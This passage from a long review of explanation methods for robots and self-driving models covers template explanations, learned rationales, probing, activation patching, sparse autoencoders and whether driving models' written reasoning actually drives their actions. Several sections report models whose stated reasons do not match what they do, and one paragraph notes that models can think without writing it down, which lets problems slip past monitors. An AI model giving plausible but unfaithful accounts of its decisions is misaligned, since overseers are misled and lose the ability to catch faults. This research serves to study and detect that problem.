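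Adding a predicate can also hide the gap. Suppose the designers add "I am beside a window", and every reflection in the record is beside one. The system will then report that the robot stops when it is beside a window. This fits the record, sounds reasonable and may well predict the next stop, but if someone closes the blind, the reflection will disappear and the robot will drive on. Rudin made the same objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS. Milani and colleagues likewise warn against letting users assume causation when an explanation shows only correlation.

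Each added predicate doubles the number of combinations, so designers can't keep adding them until nothing is missing. Three predicates give eight combinations, but twenty give more than a million, and in a team each robot needs its own set. When Boggess and colleagues applied Hayes and Shah's method directly to four simulated search-and-rescue robots, it failed to answer a "when" question within an hour. They cut the time to 31 milliseconds by using knowledge of the task to decide beforehand which robots and predicates were relevant. But this limits explanations to what the designers considered relevant. If they assume that a fire has nothing to do with rescuing a victim, no explanation will include the fact that a drone was waiting for the fire to go out.

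### How well people use template answers

In one of Boggess and colleagues' examples, a drone can rescue a victim only with a ground vehicle's help. The direct adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method produces the explanation that the drone detects the victim and that one particular ground vehicle does not detect the fire, or does not detect an obstacle. This explanation leaves out the need for help. The filtered version describes the cooperation and omits the fire and the obstacle.

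They gave both kinds of answer to 116 people and asked what the robots would do in various situations. Participants got 2.3 of 6 questions right with the direct adaptation and 5.2 with the filtered version. These scores measure how useful the sentences were for prediction, but they are weak evidence of how well Hayes and Shah's method works on a single robot, where nobody has to infer cooperation.

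Short logical sentences can still be hard to follow. *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (Booth, Muise and Shah, 2019) measured how quickly, accurately and confidently people understood logical explanations of agents' actions in highway driving, emergency triage and a game called chopsticks. The length of the formula and the use of negation both made a significant difference. Negation is relevant to the corridor robot, whose answer to "why didn't you stop?" consists of two negations. Formal properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability were poor predictors of how well people understood the explanations.

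*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) observes that the team version's answers look like explanations of single decisions but describe likely behaviour. Someone who asks why a robot stopped this afternoon gets a general rule about stopping, and has to work out whether the rule applies to that stop.

When robots in a team act independently, the record may not show which task came first. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) include this uncertainty in their explanations by stating that task A *must* be complete and task B *may* need to be. In a study with 21 people, participants made more correct predictions with these explanations than with ones in Hayes and Shah's style, which the researchers had generated for each robot separately and then merged. The improvement held for all three types of question. For a simulated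 warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, however, the explanation for a "when" question contained 153 uncertain conditions and no definite ones.

### Learning what a person would have said

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) use no predicates in *Rationalization*. They aim to explain an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior", and they state that the explanation need not reflect how the agent made its decision.

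The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road full of cars and then a river on floating logs. This gave 225 moves, each with a spoken reason. To be able to score a network's explanations against correct answers, the researchers wrote a grammar that generated similar sentences for every situation in the game, and trained the network on those. The network works like translation software, but it takes the board before the move, the move and the board afterwards as input and produces a sentence.

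The earlier post-hoc explanations had the form $e = E(\pi, o, a)$. This one has the form $e = E(o, a, o')$, where $o'$ is the board after the move. It doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$, so two agents that make the same move for different reasons get the same sentence.

Depending on the map, 69% to 80% of the network's sentences matched the grammar's rule for the situation. Always choosing the most common rule would have scored 17% to 20%. These figures measure how well a sentence suits the board and don't depend on how an agent chose its move.

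Ehsan and colleagues then showed 53 adults videos of three robots fetching food, and asked them to imagine that their survival depended on it. The robots behaved identically, but one gave rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed utility values, the kind of number such agents use to choose between actions. Participants were most satisfied with the robot that gave rationales, which one of them said "felt like a friend rather than a robot." They were least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers, although its output was the closest to a real decision process.

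*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) describes a network trained directly on more than 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players. The researchers dropped the word "rationalization", partly because it can suggest making excuses. A group of 128 people rated the network's sentences on confidence in the agent, human-likeness, adequate justification and understandability. The sentences scored well above reasons drawn at random from the collection and below the best human ones. But human players made the moves in the videos, so the ratings cannot show whether the sentences described a machine's reasons.

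In another study, 65 people compared two versions of the generator. One used a 7-by-7 window around the frog, which was about as much as an agent needed to learn the game. The other used the whole board, so it could cite a distant log that an agent with the smaller view could not have considered. Forty-eight people said the whole-board version gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the other version.

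### Tying the words to a car's attention

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to keep natural sentences while connecting them to the controller. Their dataset, BDD-X, has 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, which total more than 77 hours and include over 26,000 actions. For each action, annotators wrote what the driver did and, separately, why. BDD-X is still a benchmark for driving explanations. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of the language of such explanations, uses BDD-X's sentences as a stand-in for realistic driving commentary.

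Kim and colleagues first trained a controller to predict acceleration and changes of course from video. Like Kim and Canny's network, it has an attention layer. They then froze the controller and trained a second network to write the sentences, giving it the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course as well as image features. They compared three degrees of connection between the two networks:

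- With strong alignment, the writer uses only the image features that the controller's attention has already weighted.
- With weak alignment, the writer has its own attention, and training penalises it for departing from the controller's.
- The version they call rationalisation has its own attention and no such penalty.

If $\alpha^c_i$ is the controller's weight on region $i$ and $\alpha^j_i$ the writer's, the penalty for one frame is

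$$L_a = \lambda_a \sum_i \alpha^c_i\,(\log \alpha^c_i - \log \alpha^j_i)$$

where $\lambda_a$ sets its strength. It is zero when the two maps are identical. If the controller puts 0.8 on the car ahead and 0.2 on a road sign, while the writer puts 0.5 on each, the sum is about 0.19.

Aligning the explanations with the controller's attention changed the text. In one clip, the controller attended to a slow car in front and the aligned explanations mentioned it, whereas the rationalisation was that the car was turning right. The aligned explanations were also closer to the annotators' wording. Yet when human judges rated explanations for 250 clips, a majority of judges accepted 66.0% of the explanations with weak alignment, 64.0% with no alignment and 62.4% with strong alignment. The difference between weak and no alignment was five clips.

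These ratings again measure plausibility. Kim and Canny had filtered out regions with no effect, but Kim and colleagues did not, so the two networks may attend to the same irrelevant region. Even if both networks rely on the same traffic light, "because the light is red" could still misdescribe the information the controller used. One test would be to edit the light to green and check whether both the sentence and the predicted acceleration change, but the published evaluation includes no such test. The writer was trained on people's explanations of human driving, so its sentences should become less reliable as the controller's driving becomes less like a person's.

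### When a plausible reason is enough

Milani and colleagues object that a plausible but invalid rationale may increase people's unfounded trust in an agent. The Frogger studies support the claim that such rationales can increase trust, since people had more confidence in the agent when the sentences drew on more of the board than the agent needed. The studies did not test whether anyone made a worse decision after believing a false sentence.

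Ehsan and colleagues defend rationales by arguing that people often lack access to their own reasons too. When pressed, people give a plausible reason, and others accept it as some insight into their minds. Rationales are also quick to produce and easy for non-experts to understand, and engineers who need a more accurate account can use other tools. This defence is reasonable for a passenger whose car has just braked. The explanation "The light is red" is useful if the light is red, regardless of what the network computed, and the passenger can check by looking up.

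The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds. We can often guess a colleague's reasons because we would have had similar ones, but Ehsan and colleagues note that trial-and-error agents do not learn Frogger the way people do. Their defence is weakest when something has gone wrong, yet they give failures as a main reason for wanting explanations, so that an operator can retrain the agent or report a bug. A network trained on people's justifications of their moves will tend to produce justifications for mistakes too. When the robot stopped at the reflection, the template system would have given its odd answer about batteries and docks, which might have led a technician to look further, while the learned system would probably have answered that a person was in the way.

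Ehsan and colleagues proposed an experiment that would add more and more errors to the rationales to see how inaccurate they can get before people lose confidence.

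## Reading the internal activity of robot control models

A network trained on people's justifications can describe a robot's move without any access to the robot's policy. Reading the policy's internal activity avoids that problem, but researchers still have to show that the information they find there affects what the robot does. In 2026, several groups tested this on vision-language-action models (VLAs), in simulation and on real robot arms.

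### From images and words to movement

Engineers usually build a VLA on a vision-language model, or VLM, a network already trained on images and text. The VLM divides each camera image into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words. Each piece becomes a *token*, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. In each layer, a token can take in information from other tokens, so in later layers the numbers for the word "cup" may also reflect where the cup is in the picture. Researchers record these numbers as the model's internal activity.

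Models differ most in the last stage. OpenVLA describes each small arm movement with seven values for the change in position, the change in orientation and the gripper. It picks the values one at a time, each from 256 preset bins, much as a language model picks words. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, instead uses a smaller network called the *action expert*, which draws on the VLM's activity and produces 50 movements at once.

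The action expert learns by turning noise into movements, a method called *flow matching*. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, set out the training rule. It mixes a demonstrated movement $x_1$ with a random one $x_0$, and the expert has to predict the velocity $v$ that leads from the random one to the demonstrated one:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad v = x_1 - x_0$$

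Suppose the demonstrated movement is 2 cm to the right and the random one is 4 cm to the left, so $x_1 = 2$ and $x_0 = -4$. Halfway between them, $x_t$ is −1 and the correct velocity is 6. When the robot is running, the expert starts from a random movement and adjusts it in ten steps, using the velocity it predicts at each step. If the predictions are perfect, each step from −4 adds 0.6 and the tenth reaches 2. The images and the instruction affect the arm only by changing these predictions.

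### What a linear probe recovers

The simplest way to read the activity is with a *linear probe*. For an activity vector $h$, the probe computes a weighted sum, $w^\top h + b$, and a positive result means "yes". Researchers choose the weights using frames for which they know the answer, then test the probe on new frames. For the corridor robot, a probe for "person nearby" might have $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. Activity of (0.9, 0.2) gives 1.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.6, which means yes, and activity of (0.3, 0.4) gives −0.8, which means no. Using such a simple probe makes it less likely that the probe computes an answer the network never did.

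When Jiang and colleagues told robots to pick up a different object in plain view, the robots mostly went for the original one. The researchers also trained probes on two of the models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots. They used ten simulated scenes with six objects each and changed only which object the instruction named. The probes identified the named object with essentially perfect accuracy. Yet in simulation, π0.5 went for that object in 13.0% of trials and for the original one in 86.5%. GR00T went for the named object in 1.3% and the original in 96.5%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the newly named object in 10.8% of trials and GR00T in 4.2%.

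A technician with only the probe would conclude that the robot was reaching for the barbecue sauce because the instruction named it, even as the arm closed on the tomato sauce.

The probe result is also less surprising than it sounds, because Jiang and colleagues took their readings from the tokens of the instruction, where the object's name enters the network. The readings do rule out the explanation that the network fails because it loses the name along the way, but they give little evidence about whether the name reaches the part that moves the arm. By a measure based on attention, instruction tokens contributed 25.6% to 27.9% of π0.5's input to action generation on one simulated benchmark, about 1.7% on another and 9.7% on the real robot. Jiang and colleagues also found that further training on robot tasks had reorganised the activity around scenes more than around named objects. They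 do not claim that either of these effects causes the failure.

The instruction still has some influence. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on tasks where each scene suggests what to do, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on tasks that share a scene but have different goals. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found a similar pattern when they removed the instruction altogether. Their study covers five VLAs and more than 420,000 attempts at tasks, most of them in simulation. The table gives success rates with the correct instruction and with none:

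| Model | Scene suggests the task | Same scene, several goals |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0% |

The fifth model, SmolVLA, failed all 500 attempts without an instruction, even on the easier kind of task. Linear probes identified the type of instruction each of the five models had received with over 99% accuracy, whether or not the instruction had much effect on the model's behaviour. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

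### Restoring and replaying activity

*Activation patching* comes close to the last of the four steps for testing whether a network uses information, which is to put the information back. Researchers run the network once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one. They then repeat the altered run, but at one layer they substitute the activity from the correct run. With $M$ for the error in the predicted movement, the effect of layer $\ell$ is

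$$\text{effect}(\ell) = M(\text{altered run, layer } \ell \text{ restored}) - M(\text{altered run})$$

If the altered instruction gives an error of 0.30 and restoring layer 5 lowers it to 0.18, the effect is −0.12, and layer 5 carries something the movement depends on.

Wulff and Cangelosi applied this method to the parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that generate movements, using 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations. They altered the instructions by substituting synonyms, more general words, reversed directions ("right" for "left") or objects that were not in the scene, or by leaving the instruction empty. Reversed directions and empty instructions had a strong effect on both models. Substituting an absent object had little effect, and in GR00T the effect was about the same as that of a synonym. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that naming another object rarely redirected a robot.

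Reversing directions in the instructions had some of the largest effects on GR00T's predicted movements but hardly changed the overall pattern of its activity. An engineer who looked for the biggest changes in activity would have missed one of the most important changes in the instruction.

Patching every layer takes many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Wulff and Cangelosi compared these estimates with direct measurements. For GR00T, the correlation between the two was 0.95. For π0.5, it was 0.09, no better than chance, and for reversed directions the two methods gave effects of opposite sign. Researchers therefore can't assume that gradient estimates will work on a new model without checking them.

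Wulff and Cangelosi always measured error against the original demonstration. A model that correctly predicted a move to the right when given the word "right" would still count as wrong if the demonstration had gone left. Their results show that the words influence the predicted movement, but not that the model understands them. No robot acted on the predictions.

Grant and colleagues edited the models' internal activity while simulated robots acted. In scenes that allowed several goals, they replaced the instruction with filler words. Then, at one early layer of π0.5's VLM, they added the average difference between the layer's activity with the real instruction and its activity with the filler. The robot completed the intended task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 6 of 150 when they added a random change of the same size. Similar edits worked on four of the five models, but not on OpenVLA-OFT.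 This is much better evidence than a probe provides that the VLM's activity helps choose the goal, because adding the information changes what the robot does.

In their best-known experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded a robot control model's internal activity during one task and replayed it while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In π0.5, they overwrote the action expert's activity in layers 16 and 17 at every moment. Across 1,968 attempts, the robot's movements resembled the recorded task more than the requested one 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. Random activity of the same size gave results roughly at chance. The effect was much weaker in SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%), where chance is about 50%.

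The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They instructed the robot to put a soft toy in a bowl but replayed the model's internal activity from a block-stacking task, and the arm reached for the blocks in 26 of 26 attempts. When they swapped the two tasks, the robot followed the recorded task in 18 of 26 attempts. It never followed the other task without the replay, and did so in only one of 48 attempts with random activity. The researchers then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the object's old position and either picked up a different block or closed its gripper on nothing.

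Grant and colleagues conclude that the expert's activity represents positions on the table rather than a task the robot could carry out anywhere. They think this explains why VLAs often fail in benchmarks that move objects slightly. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. π0.5's expert has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two. Overwriting them for all 50 planned movements leaves very little computation that the current camera image could affect, so one would expect the arm to repeat the recording. When Grant and colleagues left the activity alone, the arm went to the moved object, so the ordinary policy did use its cameras to find it. They note that the positions might be relative to the scene instead of fixed in the workspace, but they did not test this, which they could have done by shifting the whole simulated world.

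### Rewriting activity as a few features

Replaying all the activity at once cannot show which part had which effect. Looking at single numbers in the activity does not help much either, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small additional network that rewrites an activity vector as a combination of a few *features* from a usually large dictionary. It learns these features without names, so researchers must work out what they mean, whereas the designers of a concept bottleneck name its values in advance.

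It has an encoder, which turns the activity $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, and a decoder, which uses $z$ to build a copy $\hat h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths. This penalty favours descriptions with few active features.

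Suppose the activity is $h = (1.3, 1.6)$ and the dictionary has three features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Ignore the constants $b$ and let $\lambda = 0.1$. Using the first two features at strengths 1.3 and 1.6 reproduces $h$ exactly, but the penalty is 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29. Using only the third at strength 2 gives (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.20, for a total of 0.21. Training minimizes this total, so it favors using the third feature alone. If that feature is active only when a person is near the robot, researchers can name it.

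Recent studies often drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features. Grant and colleagues kept 64 for each token, from dictionaries four or eight times as long as the activity vector. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, kept an average of 64. Their dictionary for OpenVLA had 32,768 features for an activity vector of 4,096 numbers, but their dictionaries for π0.5 were no longer than the activity vector.

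A robot can fail when it runs on an accurate copy of its model's activity. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues' autoencoder reproduced 99.9% of the variation in activity, but running the robot on the copy cut its success rate from 68.0% to 0%. With a copy of the final layer, the success rate was 34.8%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA's bins, since a small error can put a value in the wrong bin and affect the values and movements that follow. π0.5, which has no bins, succeeded at least 95% of the time with a copy of any layer they tested. But when Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activity over all 50 planned movements before encoding it, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the copy captured over 95% of the variation. Rudin's objection to stand-in models applies here, because a nearly accurate copy may leave out what the robot needs.

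To avoid this problem, both groups edit the original activity instead of replacing it. They change a feature's strength, compute how much the copy changes, and add only that difference to $h$. Whatever the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place.

### Features tied to what the arm is doing

Researchers can name a language model's features by reading the text that activates them, but a robot's output is movement, so Jin and colleagues start from events in the movement. They reduce the path of the robot's hand to the fewest points that, joined by straight lines, stay close to the real path. These points tend to fall at events such as a grasp or a release. They group similar points using the camera image, the robot's position and gripper, and how far the task has progressed, and they discard groups that appear in fewer than half of the attempts. A separate vision-language model can then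 label a group with a short phrase. Finally, they score every active feature by whether its strength spikes, rises or falls at those moments.

In OpenVLA, setting each of the highest-scoring features to zero while the simulated robot worked lowered the average success rate from 68.0% to 48.8%. Zeroing the features that were strongest on average gave a rate of 63.5%, and zeroing random ones gave 68.7%. For this model, a feature's timing was a better guide to its importance than its average strength.

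The results for π0.5 were quite different. In the VLM, zeroing any one feature changed the success rate by less than three percentage points. In the action expert, removing a top feature almost always caused complete failure, whether the researchers had chosen it for its timing or its strength. Removing random features did much less damage. Jin and colleagues interpret this as broad sensitivity rather than evidence that particular features control particular events. In both OpenVLA and π0.5's action expert, removing features chosen for events in some tasks also did about as much damage to other tasks.

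A feature that spikes when the gripper closes is not necessarily a "grasp" feature. It may play a more general role in controlling the arm, in which case removing it would make the arm fail for reasons unrelated to grasping. Jin and colleagues say their labels describe the events and that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

Failing to find an effect is also hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues found that zeroing one feature made no difference in 54% of the concept-task combinations they tested in π0.5 and 92% of those in OpenVLA-OFT. They think these networks spread a concept over several features. If so, the remaining features could keep the robot's behavior the same after one is removed, even if the removed feature normally contributes to that behavior.

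Changing a feature's strength can affect how a robot does a task without making it fail. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one feature in π0.5's expert by 1.5, the simulated arm lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average and still succeeded in all 30 attempts. Changing another feature raised the bowl by 7.2 cm, and the arm succeeded in all 20 attempts. However, the first feature came from the random sample, so the ranking by events had not selected it.

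### Changing features while a real arm moves

Jin and colleagues also tried this on one arm of a real Mobile ALOHA robot, with π0.5 trained to approach either red or yellow chips. They varied the layout so the robot had to look for the right colour. Weakening selected features at the expert's last layer left the hand farther from the chips it had been told to approach. Results at earlier layers were noisier. The edits could make the robot follow the instruction less well, but they did not let the researchers reliably control which colour it chose.

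The researchers kept the changes small. In simulation, success collapsed over a narrow range as they weakened a feature, and a slightly excessive change could make the arm unstable. On a real robot, that could cause large, sudden movements that endanger the machine and anyone nearby. Jin and colleagues have not established safe limits, and they describe choosing the right feature and strength for a desired movement as an open problem. Their method also uses only the path of the hand, so it would not detect an event if an object slipped from the gripper while the hand kept moving as planned.

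In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies language models, had shifted over the past year from seeking full explanations of networks toward work that could improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring tools. Lindsey wrote that the company needs to investigate and catch unwanted behaviour in current models, and that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems.

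## Robots and cars that write out reasoning before they act

Some VLAs write out their reasoning every time they act. The corridor robot might write "A person has stepped out of a doorway, so I will stop" and then output the command to stop. Kim and colleagues' system produced similar sentences for dashcam videos, but here the policy itself writes the sentence before it acts, so the words can help produce the action. Researchers call this *embodied chain-of-thought*, after the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer a question.

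### Two routes from the image to the action

With $z$ for the reasoning text, the probability that the policy writes $z$ and then takes action $a$ is

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(a \mid z, o)\,\pi(z \mid o)$$

The policy writes the text from the observation $o$, then uses both to choose the action. The observation can affect the action directly or through the text. This design falls between a concept bottleneck, where the observation affects the action only through the concepts, and a post-hoc explanation, which has no effect on the action. We can't tell from the formula how much the text contributes.

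Suppose the robot sees a person, writes "A person is in the way" and stops with probability 0.99. We then replace the sentence with "The corridor is clear" and leave the image unchanged. If the probability of stopping falls to 0.02, the decision depended mostly on the text. If it only falls to 0.97, the robot was stopping because of the image, and the sentence had little effect. In ordinary use, nobody could tell these two robots apart, because both write the same sentence and stop.

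Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define what it would take for such text to be faithful. They divide a car's reasoning into a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification for the next move ($z_2$) and the manoeuvre itself ($z_3$), such as "yield" and "keep lane". In a faithful policy, each stage depends only on the one before:

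$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\,p(z_2 \mid z_1)\,p(z_3 \mid z_2)\,p(a \mid z_3)$$

The image enters only at the start, so this is effectively a concept bottleneck made of sentences. The definition also implies an intervention test. If someone replaces "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right regardless of what the image shows.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict for a usable car. Keeping to the lane requires a different path on a bend than on a straight road, and the words "keep lane" don't describe the shape of the bend. The planner that Foutter and colleagues train still receives the image when it chooses a path. It would be more practical to require that the text determine which manoeuvre the car makes and the image determine the manoeuvre's exact shape.

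Intervening on every sentence is impractical during training, so they check consistency instead. A judge decides whether the description matches the image, whether the justification follows from the description, whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification, and whether the path matches both the manoeuvre and the justification. With $R(u,v)$ equal to 1 if a pair is consistent and 0 if not, the score for a whole decision is

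$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

One failed check makes the score 0. Foutter and colleagues argue that a faithful policy passes all five checks if the judge makes no mistakes, but they point out that a policy can pass them all without being faithful. The corridor robot that stops with probability 0.97 whatever the text says would pass every check, because its description is accurate, its justification is sensible and it does stop. The checks compare the text with the action but don't show what produced the action.

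Their argument also assumes that when text causes an action, the action matches the text. If a robot arm closed its gripper whenever the text read "release", the text would affect the arm's actions but mislead anyone who relied on it.

### Changing the text and watching the path

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran the intervention test on four driving models. The researchers, at the Korean university KAIST, chose models that connect text to movement in different ways:

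- AutoVLA writes several steps of reasoning and then picks movements from a fixed list.
- Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, both from Nvidia, write one sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." An action expert then produces the path. Alpamayo-1.5 has had extra training by trial and error.
- ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, but its planner reads an internal summary instead of the written answers.

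Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed, edited the model's text, and had the model plan its path again. In some runs they deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length. In others they changed its meaning by having a language model rewrite the decision, negating it with a template, or inserting the decision from another scene.

A network may react to any change in wording, so they also tried a paraphrase that kept the meaning. With $D$ for the average distance between corresponding points on two paths, the effect of an edit is

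$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}}, a_{\text{original}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrased}}, a_{\text{original}})$$

If a rewrite moves the path by 0.8 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 m, the change in meaning gets credit for 0.6 m. For scale, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. They used 799 scenes from a dataset called DriveLM and 349 from Nvidia's PhysicalAI-AV. The table shows the average effects, with the largest of the three changes in meaning for each model:

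| Model | Dataset | Text deleted | Meaning changed | Cameras blanked | Meaning as share of cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 0.450 m | 0.196 m | 2.37 m | 8.3% |
| ORION | DriveLM | 0.178 m | 0.107 m | 2.41 m | 4.4% |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 m | 0.261 m | 2.58 m | 10.1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 m | 0.483 m | 3.24 m | 14.9% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 m | 0.639 m | 3.28 m | 19.46% |

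AutoVLA and ORION depended more on having some text than on what it meant. This may be because empty or garbled text differs from the proper sentences these networks have always been given. With Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the sentence made almost no difference, but all three changes in meaning moved the path by about half a metre or more.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text is only weakly connected to the driving. The evidence for this is fairly good for AutoVLA and ORION, but the 19.46% figure for Alpamayo-1.5 is harder to interpret, because blanking the cameras removes the view of the road, while many of the text edits call for only a small change. If the text changes from "nudge left" to "nudge right" and the car follows it exactly, the path may shift by only a metre or so. We can't call 0.64 m a weak response without knowing how far the car would have moved if it had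 followed the edited text exactly.

A car should also ignore some of these edits. In one example from Foutter and colleagues, an edit replaces a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing with a statement that the path is clear. A car that stopped anyway would not count as faithful under their definition, even though stopping is safer. The direct route from image to action makes the text less faithful, but it also protects against mistakes in the text.

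In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model's text had cited from the camera frames, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again from the start. They did this for 157 objects cited by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 cited by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 cited by AutoVLA. The new text stopped citing the missing object, so the text does depend on the images. But the planned path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, while the path stayed about the same. The researchers give examples of this mismatch but don't report how often it happened.

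### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited text describes what the car does. In scenes where the text named a direction, they compared it with the side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance.

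A common cause could reconcile this with the editing results, in which AutoVLA's path hardly responded to the meaning of its text. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and if the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path could each follow it separately. The text would then predict the turn well without causing it.

The Alpamayo result depends on how the researchers measured direction. They used the path's endpoint, which works well for turns but poorly for nudges, and the Alpamayo examples in the study are all nudges. Suppose the text reads "nudge right" and the car moves half a metre to the right, but the road has curved 3 m to the left by the end of the path. The path ends 2.5 m to the left, so the scene counts as a contradiction. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended 7.06 m apart at the median on DriveLM, which suggests proper turns.

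Bends may not explain everything. If the cars had made half-metre nudges in both directions and the bends had cancelled out, the median endpoints should have been about a metre apart, but they were 0.01 m apart for Alpamayo-1.5 and 0.27 m for Alpamayo-R1. With so few scenes, though, the bends may not have cancelled out. Measuring each path from the centre of its lane would help settle this. The editing experiment can't settle it because its scores measure how far the path moved but not in which direction.

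The mismatch between reasoning and planned path is easier to see when a car should be standing still, because a bend in the road can't explain the movement. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) describes driving models that receive some information as text along with the images. When the researchers added a small sideways offset to that text, the planned path went badly wrong. In one scene, the models' reasoning still correctly identified a red light and the need to wait, but the planned path had the car moving. The planner was relying on a shortcut in the text input that did not appear in the reasoning.

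### Correcting a car's reasoning while it drives

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's text can matter. The researchers corrected the text while the model drove in a simulator, without changing the model itself. They trained a second model to predict, from the camera images and an unfinished sentence, whether the finished sentence would be correct. If a correct ending looked unlikely, the second model raised the probability of next words that would improve the prediction.

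In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 was approaching a left turn with a yellow arrow. Its written reasoning cited the green light for traffic going straight, and the car planned to accelerate. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with text about the arrow, the car slowed towards a stop, and the best of six predicted paths was on average 2.02 m from the recorded drive, down from 8.83 m.

The corrections raised the share of accurate texts from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. On the 300 clips where the uncorrected car had strayed furthest from the recorded drive, collisions fell from 46 clips (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%). Over all 888 clips, the change was small and not statistically significant. Having the model write four sentences and using the best one took about as much computing time as the corrections but left collisions on those 300 clips at 15.33%.

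Part of the gain may come from more cautious driving. On the hard clips, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and a car that brakes more often should hit fewer things whether or not its reasons are right. The result is still useful evidence about faithfulness, because more text about braking led to more braking. The words affected the car in the direction they suggested, which Karnik and colleagues call *actionability*. This also fits the editing experiment, in which Alpamayo-1.5 responded to meaning more than the other three models did.

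### Training a car to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues looked at whether a model's written reasoning improves along with its driving. On 200 scenes, they compared two versions of an Alpamayo model, one trained only to imitate examples and one trained further by trial and error. An annotator judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each matched the scene. The further training often improved the path even when the text stayed the same or got worse. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the new text was better, but the overall relationship was weak and inconclusive. We would expect this if much of the improvement didn't depend on the text, although this kind of comparison can't establish causation.

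Their remedy is to reward consistency directly. They fine-tuned a small vision-language model, which they named Pinocchio, to estimate the probability $c(u,v)$ that each of the five pairs is consistent. Its training labels came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 100 texts that four people also labelled, Gemini agreed with the majority on 87% to 95% of the examples, depending on the pair. Leaving out a term for correct formatting, the car's reward is

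$$r = -D(a, a^\star) + \sum_{(u,v)} \log c(u,v)$$

where $a^\star$ is the path that a human driver took. A pair that Pinocchio rates at 0.9 costs the car about 0.1, and a pair rated at 0.1 costs about 2.3, so one clear contradiction outweighs several small doubts.

They trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany:

| Extra training rewarded | Path error | All five pairs consistent |
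|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 6.117 | 27.7% |
| An accurate path | 4.169 | 43.4% |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.282 | 57.5% |
| An accurate path and Pinocchio's score | 4.324 | 61.4% |

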